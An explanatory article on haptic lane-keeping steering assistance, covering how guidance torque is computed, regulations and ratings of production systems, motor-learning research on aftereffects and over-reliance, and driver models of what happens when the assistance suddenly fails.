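# Driver reliance on haptic steering assistance and what happens when the assistance suddenly fails

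## How haptic steering assistance works and what relying on it means

Haptic steering assistance helps a driver keep a car in its lane by applying forces to the steering wheel. "Haptic" refers to the sense of touch. An electric motor in the steering system adds a torque (a turning force, measured in newton metres, N·m) that pushes the wheel towards a target path, usually the middle of the lane. Researchers call this added torque haptic guidance. The driver keeps hold of the wheel and can follow the push or overrule it. The assistance does more than a lane departure warning, which only alerts the driver, and less than automated driving, in which the driver can stop steering altogether.

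Drivers who follow haptic guidance keep their lane more accurately than drivers without it, but in the seconds after the guidance suddenly stops, some of them steer worse than people who never had it. Both effects arise from the torques that act on the steering wheel and how much of the total the driver supplies.

### One steering correction

A camera behind the windscreen detects the lane markings, and software calculates from the image how far the car is from the lane centre and which way it is pointing. The controller then predicts the car's position a short time ahead, assuming that its speed and steering-wheel angle stay the same, and corrects for the predicted error instead of the current one. *Haptic Lane-Keeping Assistance for Truck Driving* (Roozendaal, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) used a prediction time of 0.6 seconds on a real Volvo truck. *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder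 and Boer, 2011) describes a car system that used 0.7 seconds, and other designs use a full second.

The projection yields two errors. The predicted lateral error, e_y, is the distance between the car and the target path. The predicted heading error, e_θ, is the angle between the car's direction and the direction of the path. The guidance torque is a gain times a weighted sum of the two:

$$T_g = K\,(w_y e_y + w_\theta e_\theta)$$

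Both errors are signed, so the torque turns the wheel back towards the path. The heading term is included because position alone is a poor guide to how much help the car needs. A car 0.3 m left of centre needs almost no help if it already points back to the middle, but a lot if it points further left.

With no heading error, the truck's guidance adds about 0.24 N·m of torque when the predicted lateral error is 0.1 m, 1.0 N·m at 0.3 m and 2.1 N·m at 0.5 m. The torque grows faster than the error because Roozendaal and colleagues raised the lateral weight in two steps, expecting that a constant weight would make the driver and motor work against each other too often. In *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2020) add a term to the law for the rate of change of each error, for use in a University of Tokyo driving simulator. They also cap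 the torque at 5 N·m so that a driver can always overpower it.

According to Abbink and colleagues, drivers can respond to the motor's force on the steering wheel by staying relaxed and ignoring it, stiffening their arms to resist it, or giving way so readily that they amplify it. Some of this response is reflexive. When the driver and the guidance push in opposite directions, the torque they exert against each other is called conflict torque, and drivers who experience it complain of fighting the system.

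The tyres supply the remaining torque. When the front wheels point away from the direction in which they are travelling, the road pushes them back into line, and this reaches the steering wheel as self-aligning torque. In the equation that Wang and colleagues use, the wheel turns under the sum of all three:

$$J\ddot{\varphi} + B\dot{\varphi} = T_d + T_g + T_a$$

Here φ is the steering-wheel angle, J and B are the inertia and damping of the steering system, T_d is the driver's torque, T_g the guidance torque and T_a the self-aligning torque.

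In a long steady bend the wheel stands still, so the torques from the driver, the guidance and the tyres cancel. When the tyres push back with, say, 3 N·m, a driver without help has to hold all 3. If the guidance contributes 2, the driver holds only 1 and the car follows the same path. If the motor then cuts out, the driver's 1 N·m can't balance the tyres' 3, and the wheel turns back towards straight ahead until the driver supplies the missing 2. On a straight road, where the guidance torque is near zero, the same cut-out changes almost nothing.

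### Shared or traded, continuous or bandwidth

Haptic guidance is a form of shared control because the driver and the motor turn the same wheel at the same time. Under traded control, either the driver or the automation steers, and control passes from one to the other. Sheridan and Verplank drew this distinction in 1978 for people and computers working on the same task. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) apply it to cars in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, though they disagree among themselves about which is safer. They point out that a driver can use both at once, sharing the steering through haptic guidance and trading control of speed with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the car in front. A warning is not shared control, since the driver still has to decide and act alone.

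Haptic guidance also depends on the steering wheel and the road wheels moving together. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* (Marcano, Díaz and colleagues, 2020) separates it from steer-by-wire designs, which have no mechanical link between the two, so software can blend the driver's command with its own and overrule it. With the link in place, a driver who applies enough force can override the guidance. The force needed depends on the guidance's haptic authority, meaning how strongly it holds the wheel against the driver, which designers set mainly through the gain K. If they set K high enough, the driver can no longer move the wheel against the motor and the car in effect steers itself.

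Continuous guidance applies the law above at all times, however small the error. Bandwidth guidance applies no torque until the car is, or is about to be, too far from the lane centre. In one version on the Volvo truck, a constant 1.5 N·m came on when the predicted error passed 0.4 m. A second version came on at the same point but kept pulling until the error fell below 0.15 m, which brought the truck most of the way back to the centre. It follows from the torque balance that a driver under bandwidth guidance supplies all the torque most of the time, and so usually loses much less assistance when the guidance fails.

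### What cars on sale do

Both types are on the market. The bandwidth type is compulsory in the European Union, where passenger cars and light commercial vehicles must have an emergency lane-keeping system. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) describes a system that corrects the car's path for a limited time and only when the driver is leaving the lane unintentionally. At a dashed line, the system only has to warn the driver, because drivers may lawfully cross such lines and it is difficult with current technology to tell whether they mean to. The regulation also lets manufacturers correct the path by braking individual wheels, and a car that does so has no haptic guidance in the sense used here.

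Lane centring is the continuous type. Whether it amounts to shared control depends on what happens when the driver moves the wheel, which varies by manufacturer. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, tested this with a gentle manoeuvre from one side of the lane to the other. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist kept assisting while the driver steered, whereas General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stopped. The Tesla driver then had to switch the system on again, while the GM system resumed by itself, sometimes after a lag, once the driver had centred the car and stopped steering. The journal version, *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2025), describes the systems as they were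 at the time of the study, and software updates may have changed them since.

So Ford and Nissan sold shared control, while Tesla and GM sold something much closer to traded control. But in the institute's survey of 1,260 owners, drivers of all four makes tended to believe that their system kept helping while they steered. A Tesla or GM owner who believed this could steer around a pothole and then expect a torque that was no longer there. Super Cruise and BlueCruise also allow hands-free driving under certain conditions, and a driver with no hands on the wheel cannot feel the guidance through it.

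Rating bodies now favour shared steering. IIHS asks that lane centring encourage drivers to share the steering and stay on when they adjust the wheel. *Assisted Driving* (2026), from the European car-rating programme Euro NCAP, sets out a test that scores the torque needed to steer with the assistance on. The car travels at 72 km/h while a steering input moves it within its lane, as if around a pothole. A car that needs no more than 2.5 N·m earns full marks for effort. One that needs 5 N·m (the Tokyo cap) or more earns no marks for how its assistance responds.

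### Measuring lane keeping

Lateral error is the car's distance from the lane centre, in metres. Its standard deviation describes how much the car wanders around its own average position, so a driver who holds a steady line 0.3 m left of centre has a sizeable error but almost no standard deviation. Time to line crossing is the number of seconds until the car would leave its lane if it kept moving the same way.

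The last of these is the best indicator of danger. A car whose tyre is 0.5 m from the line and drifting towards it at 0.25 m per second has two seconds left. If it drifts twice as fast, it has only one second, even though its lateral error at that instant is the same. A wider vehicle also has less room to drift. The Volvo truck was 2.5 m wide in a 3.6 m lane, which left 0.55 m on either side when it was centred.

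### Reliance and over-reliance

Reliance is the degree to which a driver lets the guidance steer instead of supplying the torque themselves. It differs from trust, which is what the driver believes about the system. A driver may distrust the system and still let it steer through a bend because that is less tiring. Wang and colleagues express reliance as a number between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the guidance torque the driver's arms counteract. At 1, the arms cancel the torque entirely; near 0, they let it through, and the driver relies heavily on the guidance.

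Relying on the assistance is not a fault in itself. A driver who cancelled every push would do more work and get no benefit from the system. Drivers over-rely on the assistance when they could not make up for a failure in time, which depends partly on the road and the speed. A driver who supplies 1 N·m of the 3 N·m steering torque may have ample time on a gentle curve at 60 km/h but too little on a tight one at 120 km/h.

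Euro NCAP measures, for another purpose, how far a driver could rely on a production car. In the S-bend test of Euro NCAP (2026), the car goes through two opposite bends at 60, 80, 100 and 130 km/h while the test driver tries not to steer. A car that stays in its lane at every speed gets full marks, but this also means that its driver could stop steering there without immediate consequences. According to the introduction to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers systems that assist with steering and speed together, the better a system works, the more its driver will trust it and the less closely the driver will supervise it over time. This is a plausible premise more than a finding. Abbink and colleagues noted in 2011 that long-term use, over-reliance and loss of skill had received little experimental attention.

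### Three kinds of failure

In the simplest failure, the guidance torque T_g drops to zero, perhaps because lane markings run out, dirt covers the camera or a component breaks. The driver then has to make up the torque the system was supplying a moment before. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side. If its front wheels straightened at once at 100 km/h, it would reach the outer line in about 1.3 seconds in the gentler of Euro NCAP's two bends (radius 787 m) and 0.9 seconds in the tighter one (374 m). These are lower limits, because real steering takes time to unwind and the driver's hands slow it further. A driver who has adapted to the guidance may also keep steering as though it were still there, and the resulting error is called an aftereffect.

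Guidance can also steer to the wrong place. Wang and colleagues give the examples of a system that misjudges the radius of a curve and one that keeps the car in the lane centre despite an obstacle there. The driver then has to steer against the guidance torque. In the earlier bend, where the tyres push back with 3 N·m, a guidance torque of 2 N·m in the wrong direction means the driver must apply 5 N·m, compared with 3 N·m if the guidance had simply stopped. The wheel may feel as firm as it did when the guidance was right, so a driver who relies on the guidance gets little sign through the hands that anything is wrong.

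In the remaining case, the guidance ends and a light, sound or vibration alerts the driver. Takeover time is the time from the warning, or from the failure if there is no warning, until the driver is steering again. Most of what researchers know about takeover comes from traded control. De Winter and colleagues cite a count of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from systems that had been doing all the driving. Drivers in those experiments had not been steering, whereas a driver under haptic guidance has hands on the wheel when the warning comes and may be applying some torque.

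A silent failure is one that the system does not announce. The EU regulation requires a constant visual warning when emergency lane keeping fails, without delay if the fault is electrically detectable. But a controller that misreads a bend detects no fault, so it gives no warning. Drivers can also miss a loss of guidance when the system is working correctly, because the UN rules recognise a stand-by mode in which the system is on but produces no steering output. In one test, Euro NCAP covers a sensor while the car drives with assistance active, and gives eight of the ten points if the assistance cancels within two minutes. Only the other two points depend on a visual warning, which may come up to five minutes after the sensor is covered. A separate item rewards cars that mark any drop in assistance with a sound or a vibration.

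## Motor-learning experiments on what happens when guiding forces are removed

When guidance cuts out in a bend, the driver has to make up the missing torque, even if the system had only been on for a second. Motor-learning experiments suggest two further problems after longer use. One is the aftereffect of adapting to a force. The other is that a person who learns a task with constant help may not learn to do it from the task's own cues, a claim psychologists call the guidance hypothesis. Most of the evidence comes from people moving handles and levers in a laboratory, so its relevance here depends on how well it carries over to driving.

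### The aftereffect

Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi (1994) had people reach for targets while a force pushed on their hand. The push distorted their movements at first, but the movements recovered with practice. When the experimenters suddenly removed the force, people's hands veered the opposite way, along paths that roughly mirrored the first distorted ones. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi inferred that the nervous system had gradually built a model of the force and used it to predict and cancel the push.

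In a 1997 experiment by Shadmehr and Brashers-Krug, 60 people held the handle of a robot and made 10 cm reaches lasting about half a second. The robot pushed sideways, with more force the faster the hand moved. On 33 of every 192 reaches, chosen at random, it did not push, and the trained hand curved to the opposite side. Most of the improvement came in the first 150 reaches, a little over a minute of movement. In *Preparing drivers for dangerous situations* (2011), de Winter and Dodou used this experiment to illustrate their warning that a driver could make the same kind of error when haptic guidance switches off.

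People who faced the opposite force five minutes after training at first compensated for the old one and did worse than beginners. After five and a half hours this effect had disappeared, but people who came back five months later still handled the original force better than they had during training. If steering works the same way, a driver who goes straight from a car with guidance to one without it will make larger errors than one who changes cars the next morning.

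People can also cope with a force without learning to counter it, by tensing the whole arm to resist a push from any direction. Tensing should leave no aftereffect, because a tense arm does not push in any particular direction when the force disappears. Drivers should likewise have more to unlearn the more readily they follow the guidance, and little if they stiffen their arms against it.

In the bend from the previous section, the tyres push back with 3 N·m and the guidance supplies 2. A driver who meets the guidance for the first time and still applies the usual 3 N·m puts 5 N·m on the wheel in total, and the car cuts towards the inside of the bend. With practice, the driver eases off to 1 N·m. If the guidance then stops and the driver still applies 1 N·m, the car runs wide, which is the opposite error. The loss of torque alone would explain that error once, but with an aftereffect the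 driver may repeat it at the next bend, even knowing that the guidance has gone.

Adaptation may also begin very quickly. *Rapid Changes in Movement Representations during Human Reaching* (Mathew, Lefevre and Crevecoeur, 2020) discusses experiments in which people stopped partway to a target, where the force was sometimes removed. An aftereffect appeared in the second part of the same movement. A driver might therefore start to adapt within a single bend.

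### The guidance hypothesis

Under the guidance hypothesis, extra help improves performance while the learner has it and worsens performance once it stops. The proposed reason is that learners rely on the help and never learn to use the information the task itself provides, such as the view of the road ahead. A display or a spoken correction could have the same effect as a guiding force.

In *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite (1994) trained people to move a lever to a target angle without being able to see it. For one group, a physical block stopped the lever at the target on 83% of practice trials. For another, the block appeared on half the trials at first, then on a third, and finally on 16%. Everyone was accurate with the block in place. Without it, the group that had used it most did worse, especially after a night's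 sleep and with a new target angle.

Practice consisted of six sessions of six trials, and the heavily guided group had to find the angle unaided in only 6 of those trials, compared with 24 for the other group. The result may be due as much to this lack of unaided practice as to dependence on the block. Winstein and colleagues also trained people who moved the lever freely and found out afterwards how far off they had been. The group with frequent physical guidance retained the least of all the groups.

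Two simulator experiments applied the idea to lane keeping. Both used learners without a driving licence, and neither put any torque on the wheel. One of them, by de Groot and colleagues (2011), is De Winter and Dodou's main driving example. In it, 60 learners drove three 8-minute practice sessions, then took one test immediately and another a day later. For one group, the seat vibrated whenever the centre of the car was more than 0.5 m from the lane centre. For another, it vibrated whenever the car was within 0.5 m. The other two groups got no feedback about their position. Both kinds of vibration improved lane keeping during practice, but the advantage over the groups without feedback shrank in the tests. Learners whose seat vibrated when they strayed did better than those whose seat vibrated when they were on course, both late in practice and in the tests.

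Vibration outside the 0.5 m band has the advantage of becoming less frequent as the learner improves. But the experiment supports bandwidth guidance less strongly than it appears to, because the vibration did not indicate a direction or do any of the steering, and no group had continuous guidance for comparison.

The other experiment did use continuous help, through a dashboard display. In *Effects of Concurrent Continuous Visual Feedback on Learning the Lane Keeping Task*, van Leeuwen, de Groot and colleagues showed 14 learners their distance from the lane centre at every moment, while 16 others drove without the display. By the third practice session, learners with the display spent 18.0% of the time within 10 cm of the lane centre, against 13.2% for the others. A day later, with the display off, the figures were 14.1% and 14.5%, respectively.

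The learners lost the benefit but were no less accurate than the others. On the second day, they held the wheel nearly still for 28.6% of the time, against 33.3% for the others, so they were still making the small corrections they had made with the display on. Van Leeuwen and colleagues suspect that the display taught people to react to the present error, when good steering depends on anticipating the next one. Haptic guidance should be less prone to this because it corrects the predicted error.

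### The case against continuous guidance

De Winter and Dodou used this research to argue against any guidance that acts throughout ordinary driving. They started from the fact that guidance sometimes disengages, either because of a fault or because the system cannot handle the situation, as in city driving. Each time this happens, the driver has to do by sight alone what they had been doing by sight and touch.

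They also thought that haptic guidance leaves it unclear who is in charge, because it can range from almost manual to almost automatic. Drivers may therefore not know whether to obey or resist it, and resisting it to avoid an obstacle could take longer than avoiding the obstacle unaided. They could cite a simulator experiment in which drivers with shared control had more collisions because the guidance did not steer them around objects in their path.

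They were also concerned about complacency, meaning too little checking of what the system is doing. They hypothesized that it would be worse under haptic guidance than under full automation, because someone supervising an automated car knows that the job is to watch, while a driver under haptic guidance finds it comfortable to give way to the wheel. They had no experiment that compared the two directly. Their worry about skill loss came largely from aviation, where pilots who rarely fly by hand may get worse at it.

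As a remedy, they proposed warning the driver or using bandwidth guidance. They thought automatic lane keeping would be better for drivers who want accuracy and low effort in routine driving. They relied heavily on experiments with levers and robot handles because, they acknowledged, there was little research on what happens to drivers when shared control stops.

### Steering training that fades out the help

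Experiments with torque on a steering wheel fit the guidance hypothesis less well. Marchal-Crespo, McHughen and colleagues (2009), in *The effect of haptic guidance, aging, and initial skill level*, taught 62 people to steer a simulated wheelchair along a winding line at 2 m per second. The torque, at most 2 N·m, came from the same kind of law as in a car. The gains adjusted themselves as the person drove:

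$$G_{i+1} = f\,G_i + g\,|x_i - x_d|$$

Here G_i is a gain at time step i, x_i is the actual position or direction, and x_d is the desired one. The factor f lies between 0 and 1, so the guidance weakens when the person steers well. The second term, scaled by the constant g, strengthens the guidance again when the error grows.

Everyone practised unaided on the first day. A week later, one group drove 15 trials with guidance and then 5 without, while the other drove all 20 without. After another week, everyone drove unaided again. Among people aged 18 to 30, those who had trained with guidance had improved more, though the difference was only narrowly significant (p = 0.042, one-tailed). Among those aged 65 to 92, the benefit was significant only for the less skilled. When the guidance ended, errors were not significantly larger than just before it began. However, the torque had already become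 small by then, and participants knew when it would end, so the result has little bearing on a sudden failure.

De Winter and Dodou cited this experiment as evidence that guidance as needed works better than fixed guidance, but it had no fixed-guidance group. The laboratory's earlier experiment did include such a group, which performed slightly better immediately after training than people who had practised without guidance. That result counts against the simplest form of the guidance hypothesis.

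One possible explanation is that guidance is good at teaching timing. *A robotic wheelchair trainer*, which extended the work to children steering a real wheelchair with a joystick, suggests that people learn from guidance when to begin a turn and when to straighten up. The exact shape of a movement seems harder to teach with guidance. In *Learning to perform a new movement with robotic assistance*, a robot guided people's hands along an unfamiliar path, and their accuracy decayed within a few movements once they had to follow the path without the robot's help.

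In *Cyber Racing Coach* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), 48 people steered a simulated race car while software controlled the speed. Each person drove 8 unaided laps, then 25 training laps and, after a ten-minute break, 8 more unaided laps. One group trained with no help and another with full help throughout. For a third group, the help began at full strength and faded according to how well each person drove, with none in the last laps. Scores ran from 0 to 100 and combined lap time, completion and how far the car strayed off the track.

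| Training in Shen and colleagues | Unaided score before | Score late in training | Unaided score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 43 | about 70 | 68 |
| Full help | 39 | about 95 | 63 |
| Fading help | 50 | about 85 | 87 |

Drivers with full help dropped from about 95 to 63 when they lost it, which left them roughly level with the self-taught drivers (the difference was not statistically significant). Only the fading group did clearly better than both, and it was the only group in which everybody finished every unaided lap. Its drivers also strayed least, cutting or overrunning the track edge by an average of 19 m² per lap, compared with 111 m² after full help. Shen and colleagues attribute the poor result after full help to the abrupt change, which left drivers hesitant and late into their turns.

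At full strength, the system in this experiment also applied a torque that cancelled the driver's own, so the driver could not overrule it as they could with haptic guidance. These people were closer to passengers with their hands on the wheel. The fading group also had some practice at driving unaided before the test, as Winstein's lightly guided group did. The test came only ten minutes after training, so the study shows what people could do soon afterwards but not what they would remember weeks later.

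### From learners to licensed drivers

The aftereffect finding applies to licensed drivers more readily than the guidance hypothesis does. The healthy adults in the reaching experiments had been reaching for things all their lives and still adapted to the force within a few hundred movements, so existing skill does not seem to prevent adaptation. Simulator experiments have since found short-lived aftereffects with continuous steering guidance. The size of these aftereffects is harder to predict from the reaching experiments, because a half-second reach is nearly over before the person can correct it deliberately, whereas a driver can see the car drifting and respond if there is room.

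The guidance hypothesis is about how people learn a skill, and the participants in the lane-keeping experiments had no licence. They are more like someone learning to drive in a car that centres itself in the lane than someone with twenty years of driving experience, who already knows how to steer by looking at the road.

A 2022 review by De Winter and colleagues found little experimental evidence on whether experienced drivers lose an established skill when they stop using it, since a proper test would require people to give up one way of driving for a long time. In one comparison, short-haul pilots flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, but the two groups flew different aircraft. The review's best data come from a 1950s laboratory task in which people kept a model plane level and pointing straight ahead. After one or two years without practice, they performed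 worse than at the end of training but recovered in about 15 minutes.

Those people had not practised at all, while a driver under haptic guidance still holds the wheel and can watch the road. In the same debate, Abbink argues that shared control is meant to keep drivers involved so that they can catch the system's errors. This involvement makes severe skill loss less likely than under full automation. But a 15-minute recovery is too slow for a driver whose guidance stops halfway round a fast bend.

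## Computer models of a driver who relies on the guidance

How far a car drifts when its guidance stops in a bend depends on how much of the steering the driver was doing and how soon the driver makes up the rest. Engineers can study both with driver models, which are equations that turn what a driver sees and feels into a torque on the steering wheel. They can simulate a failure in any bend, at any speed, without risk to anyone, but the results are only as realistic as the model's assumptions about how people react.

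### From the road ahead to the driver's arms

Wang and colleagues built their model specifically for haptic guidance. Their simulated driver looks at two points on the centre line of the lane. It uses the near point, 0.3 seconds of travel ahead, to judge how far the car is off the line, and the far point, one second ahead, to judge which way the road is turning. Salvucci and Gray proposed this two-point scheme in 2004, and many steering models are now based on it.

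From the two points, the driver works out a target wheel angle, φ′:

$$\varphi'(t+t_p) = a_3 e_\theta + a_2\int e_y\,dt + a_1 e_y$$

e_θ is the heading error at the far point, and e_y is the lateral error at the near point. The gains a_1, a_2 and a_3 set how strongly the driver reacts to each term. The middle term adds up the lateral error over time, so the correction grows if the car stays slightly to one side for several seconds. The delay t_p is the time the driver needs to process what they see.

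At 60 km/h, a car covers 16.7 m in one second, and on a bend with a radius of 750 m the road turns by 1.3 degrees over that distance. With the gain of 3.7 that Wang and colleagues used in their simulations, the far point alone gives a wheel angle of 4.7 degrees. Their simulated car needs about 5 degrees to follow such a bend, so the lateral error contributes only the small remainder.

The arms then convert the target angle into the driver's torque, T_d:

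$$K_d\,\varphi' + K_{nms}(\varphi' - \varphi) - K_{hg}T_g = t_{nms}\dot{T}_d + T_d$$

The right-hand side describes the muscles, which take about a tenth of a second (t_nms) to build up a torque. On the left, K_d φ′ is the torque the driver applies in response to what they see. K_nms, fixed at 1, is the gain of a reflex that pushes the wheel towards the target angle whenever its actual angle φ differs. K_hg is the reliance number described earlier, which runs from 1 (the arms cancel the guidance torque T_g) to 0 (they let it through).

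A driver who doesn't resist the guidance can also apply less torque, so Wang and colleagues lower both weights together to represent greater reliance. The table gives their settings. The torques beside them are illustrative, calculated for the 750 m bend at 60 km/h from the far-point errors alone. The guidance, which has a look-ahead time of 0.7 seconds, adds about 0.16 N·m there. All the torques are small because the bend is gentle.

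| Reliance | K_d | K_hg | Driver's torque with guidance on (N·m) | Driver's torque just after it stops (N·m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2.0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Middle | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Low | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| None (manual driving) | 4.0 | – | 0.33 | 0.33 |

While the guidance works, all three drivers hold the wheel with almost the same torque, but their arms respond differently when it stops. The low-reliance driver was applying 0.33 N·m based on what they saw, less 0.16 N·m to cancel the guidance. Once there is nothing to cancel, the full 0.33 N·m reaches the wheel within a fraction of a second. The high-reliance driver was aiming to supply only half the torque and continues to do so.

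### Fitting the model to fourteen drivers

Wang and colleagues estimated the weights for 14 men, aged 21 to 54, who drove a simulator at a fixed 60 km/h with and without guidance. The men had to follow the lane centre as accurately as they could. The fit used only data from the second half of the course, so the men had time to get used to the guidance first.

The model reproduced the driver's torque with an average score of 76% in manual driving and 69% with guidance, where 100% is a perfect match. For one man, the score with guidance was only 52%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the more complicated interaction between driver and guidance. When they ran the fitted model round the same course, its path differed from the real driver's by 0.22 m on average.

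The drivers varied widely in how far they relied on the guidance. Three had a K_hg below 0.04, so their arms let through nearly all of the guidance, and their K_d fell from about 3.7 in manual driving to 2.3. Three others had a K_hg above 0.85 and pushed as hard as they did without guidance. A designer who tuned a system for the average K_hg of 0.47 would be tuning it for a driver unlike most of these men.

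These individual values need some caution because the guidance and the driver respond to much the same errors. A fit can therefore lower both weights together and still predict nearly the same torque, as the table shows. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem. The driver's torque alone did not determine the parameters, so they made the model match the target wheel angle as well. Some of the link between a low K_hg and a low K_d may still come from the fitting.

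### A failure that nobody drove through

To study the benefits and drawbacks of reliance, Wang and colleagues simulated three drivers who differed only in their processing delay. Delays of 0.1 and 0.3 seconds represented drivers within the normal range, and 0.5 seconds represented someone tired or distracted. While the guidance worked, it made no evident difference to the driver with the shortest delay. The driver with the longest delay kept the lane much better with it, and did better still when relying on it more.

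The guidance then failed 70 seconds into the drive, in the first curve. Each simulated driver kept the weights used with guidance for one more second, then switched to the manual settings. The lateral error jumped for all three drivers, and the jump was larger the more they relied on the guidance. Relying on the guidance therefore increased the quickest driver's error after the failure, although the guidance had helped that driver little before it.

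Wang and colleagues fitted the model to data from 14 men but simulated the failure only on a computer, and the result follows partly from how they set up the simulation. With K_hg at 1, the guidance drops out of the sum of torques on the wheel, so the simulated car behaves almost as it would in manual driving whether the guidance is on or off, and a low-reliance driver could hardly have done badly. With K_hg at 0, the driver loses the guidance and has to steer with half the manual K_d for as long as the simulation holds it there. A hold of 0.2 seconds would have produced a much smaller error, and three seconds a much larger one.

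They also assumed the same one-second delay for every driver after the guidance fails, although a distracted driver would probably take longer to notice the change. They suggest that less attentive drivers might prefer to rely more on the guidance, so the drivers with most to gain from it would be the ones most likely to need more than a second when it fails.

The simulated driver also shows no aftereffect. Its manual settings return in full after one second, whereas people showed aftereffects in the reaching experiments and in simulator studies that actually switched the guidance off. Wang and colleagues consider this a simplified model for monotonous roads and think broad conclusions would be premature.

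### How far the car drifts

A simple calculation shows how much the one-second assumption matters. A car that follows a bend of radius R at speed v accelerates towards the inside of the bend at v²/R. If a share s of the steering disappears, the car loses that share of the acceleration and moves towards the outside of its lane. After t seconds, it has drifted by

$$d = s \times \frac{v^2 t^2}{2R}$$

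For example, if the assistance fails while a car is taking a bend of 750 m radius at 100 km/h and the driver is supplying half the steering, the car drifts 0.26 m in the first second and 1.0 m in two seconds. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has 0.9 m to spare on each side, so it reaches the line after about 1.9 seconds. At 60 km/h, it drifts 0.09 m in one second and 0.37 m in two, and reaches the line after 3.1 seconds.

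The formula overstates the early drift because it assumes that the wheel moves to its new angle at once and that the driver makes no correction. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, the driver corrects slightly even in the first second, because only the weights stay fixed and the driver can still see the car leaving the centre line.

At 60 km/h, the speed used in that simulation, the calculated drift in one second is less than half the typical 0.22 m gap between the fitted model's path and a real driver's. The model is therefore more useful for predicting which drivers do worse after a failure than for predicting how far they drift.

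The drift is also harder to stop than one would expect from the distances. After one second at 100 km/h, the car is moving outwards at 0.5 m per second. If the driver then applies exactly the torque the bend needs, the car stops accelerating outwards but keeps moving outwards, and crosses the line about 1.3 seconds later. To stay in the lane, the driver has to steer more sharply than the bend requires.

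The figure of half for the missing share is a guess, and the share may be larger in production cars. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) analysed 39,800 seconds of real driving in 13 production models in *Silence Is Not Assurance*. Toyota's log records when the lane keeping is steering, and the driver's median torque was 30 in the car's raw units while it was steering, compared with 135 while it was not.

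Taken at face value, these figures mean drivers supplied about 22% of the torque and the system supplied the other 78%. If the assistance failed at 100 km/h in the same bend, a driver supplying that share would drift 0.40 m in one second and reach the line in 1.5 seconds. The comparison is rough because Yang and colleagues did not record the same bends with and without assistance, and drivers apply more torque in sharp turns.

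### How soon drivers respond

Other researchers have measured the response time that Wang and colleagues assumed. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020), 20 people supervised a simulated car that steered itself round a tight bend at about 29 km/h, keeping their hands loosely on the wheel. At some point in each trial, the car began to turn slightly too much or too little without warning, and the person pulled a paddle behind the wheel to take over. Without a takeover, the car would have left the road in 2.2 seconds in the most severe failure and in nearly 20 seconds in the mildest.

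Mole and colleagues found that people left themselves more room when the failure was gentler, but also took longer to respond. Their average is a straight line:

$$T_{\text{takeover}} = 0.33 + 0.36\,T_{\text{failure}}$$

T_failure is the time to line crossing when the failure begins, and T_takeover is the time to line crossing that remains when the driver takes over, both in seconds. Drivers take over about 0.95 seconds after a failure that would take the car over the line in two seconds, and about 2.2 seconds after one that would do so in four.

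For the bend above with half the steering missing, the line predicts a response after 0.9 seconds at 100 km/h and 1.7 seconds at 60 km/h. One second is therefore a fair assumption for the fast car but too short for the slow one. By then, the two cars would have drifted by similar amounts, 0.19 m for the fast car and 0.26 m for the slow one. This extrapolates a long way, from people who supervised a car to people who help steer it.

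Responses also varied a lot around the average. About 61% of the spread came from variation between one person's trials, and 35% from differences between people. Mole and colleagues used this spread to estimate how often a driver would take over with less than half a second left before crossing the line, which they counted as leaving the lane. When the assistance fails two seconds before the car would cross the line, the estimate is 1.3%. It rises to 4.4% for drivers who are also listening for particular letters in a stream of speech.

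These drivers had good reason to react quickly, because each went through 192 trials and the car's steering went wrong in every one. Earlier research on announced takeovers suggests that a surprised driver is about a second slower. When Mole and colleagues added that second to the reaction time, more than 75% of failures ended outside the lane in their two worked examples, a 500 m bend at 60 mph and a 2,000 m motorway bend at 70 mph. In both examples the car stops turning altogether, as it would if haptic guidance failed while the driver was supplying none of the torque.

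The reason assisted drivers respond late is less clear. *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?* (2019) compares two models of slow braking after adaptive cruise control fails without warning. In one, drivers predict what the cruise control will do and react only when the car in front looms larger than they expected. In the other, they are less alert and react less strongly to the same sight. According to Mole and colleagues, both models reproduce the slow braking, but as of 2020 nobody had tried either on steering.

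Wang and colleagues in effect model a less reactive driver, with a lower K_d. A driver who expects the guidance to correct an error would instead see the car drift and wait for the wheel to move. That driver would steer later and with less torque, and the model has no term for the delay.

### How drivers steer once they respond

The two-point model is weaker on the recovery itself. In *After Vehicle Automation Fails*, DinparastDjadid, Lee and colleagues (2018) let a simulated car drift out of position while a distracting task kept the drivers' eyes off the road, then had the drivers recover. A slightly modified two-point model reproduced the car's position and heading during the recovery, but not how the drivers moved the steering wheel. How far the car strayed depended strongly on its heading and wheel angle when the recovery began, as one would expect from the outward speed in the drift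 calculation.

Real drivers tend to make one large turn of the wheel, then smaller corrections. In the experiment by Mole and colleagues, halving the time left at takeover made the first turn about 1.8 times as large. A model that reproduces the car's path but not the driver's wheel movements may be good enough to estimate lane departures. It is less useful for designing haptic guidance, because the motor has to work with the torque the driver actually applies.

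The weights might also change gradually. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) treats driver and assistance as two controllers that apply torque to the same wheel, each with its own path to follow. It multiplies the weight on the driver's path by α and the weight on the assistance's path by 1 − α, so control passes smoothly to the driver as α rises from 0 to 1. In a sudden failure, the assistance's weight drops to zero before the driver's has had time to rise.

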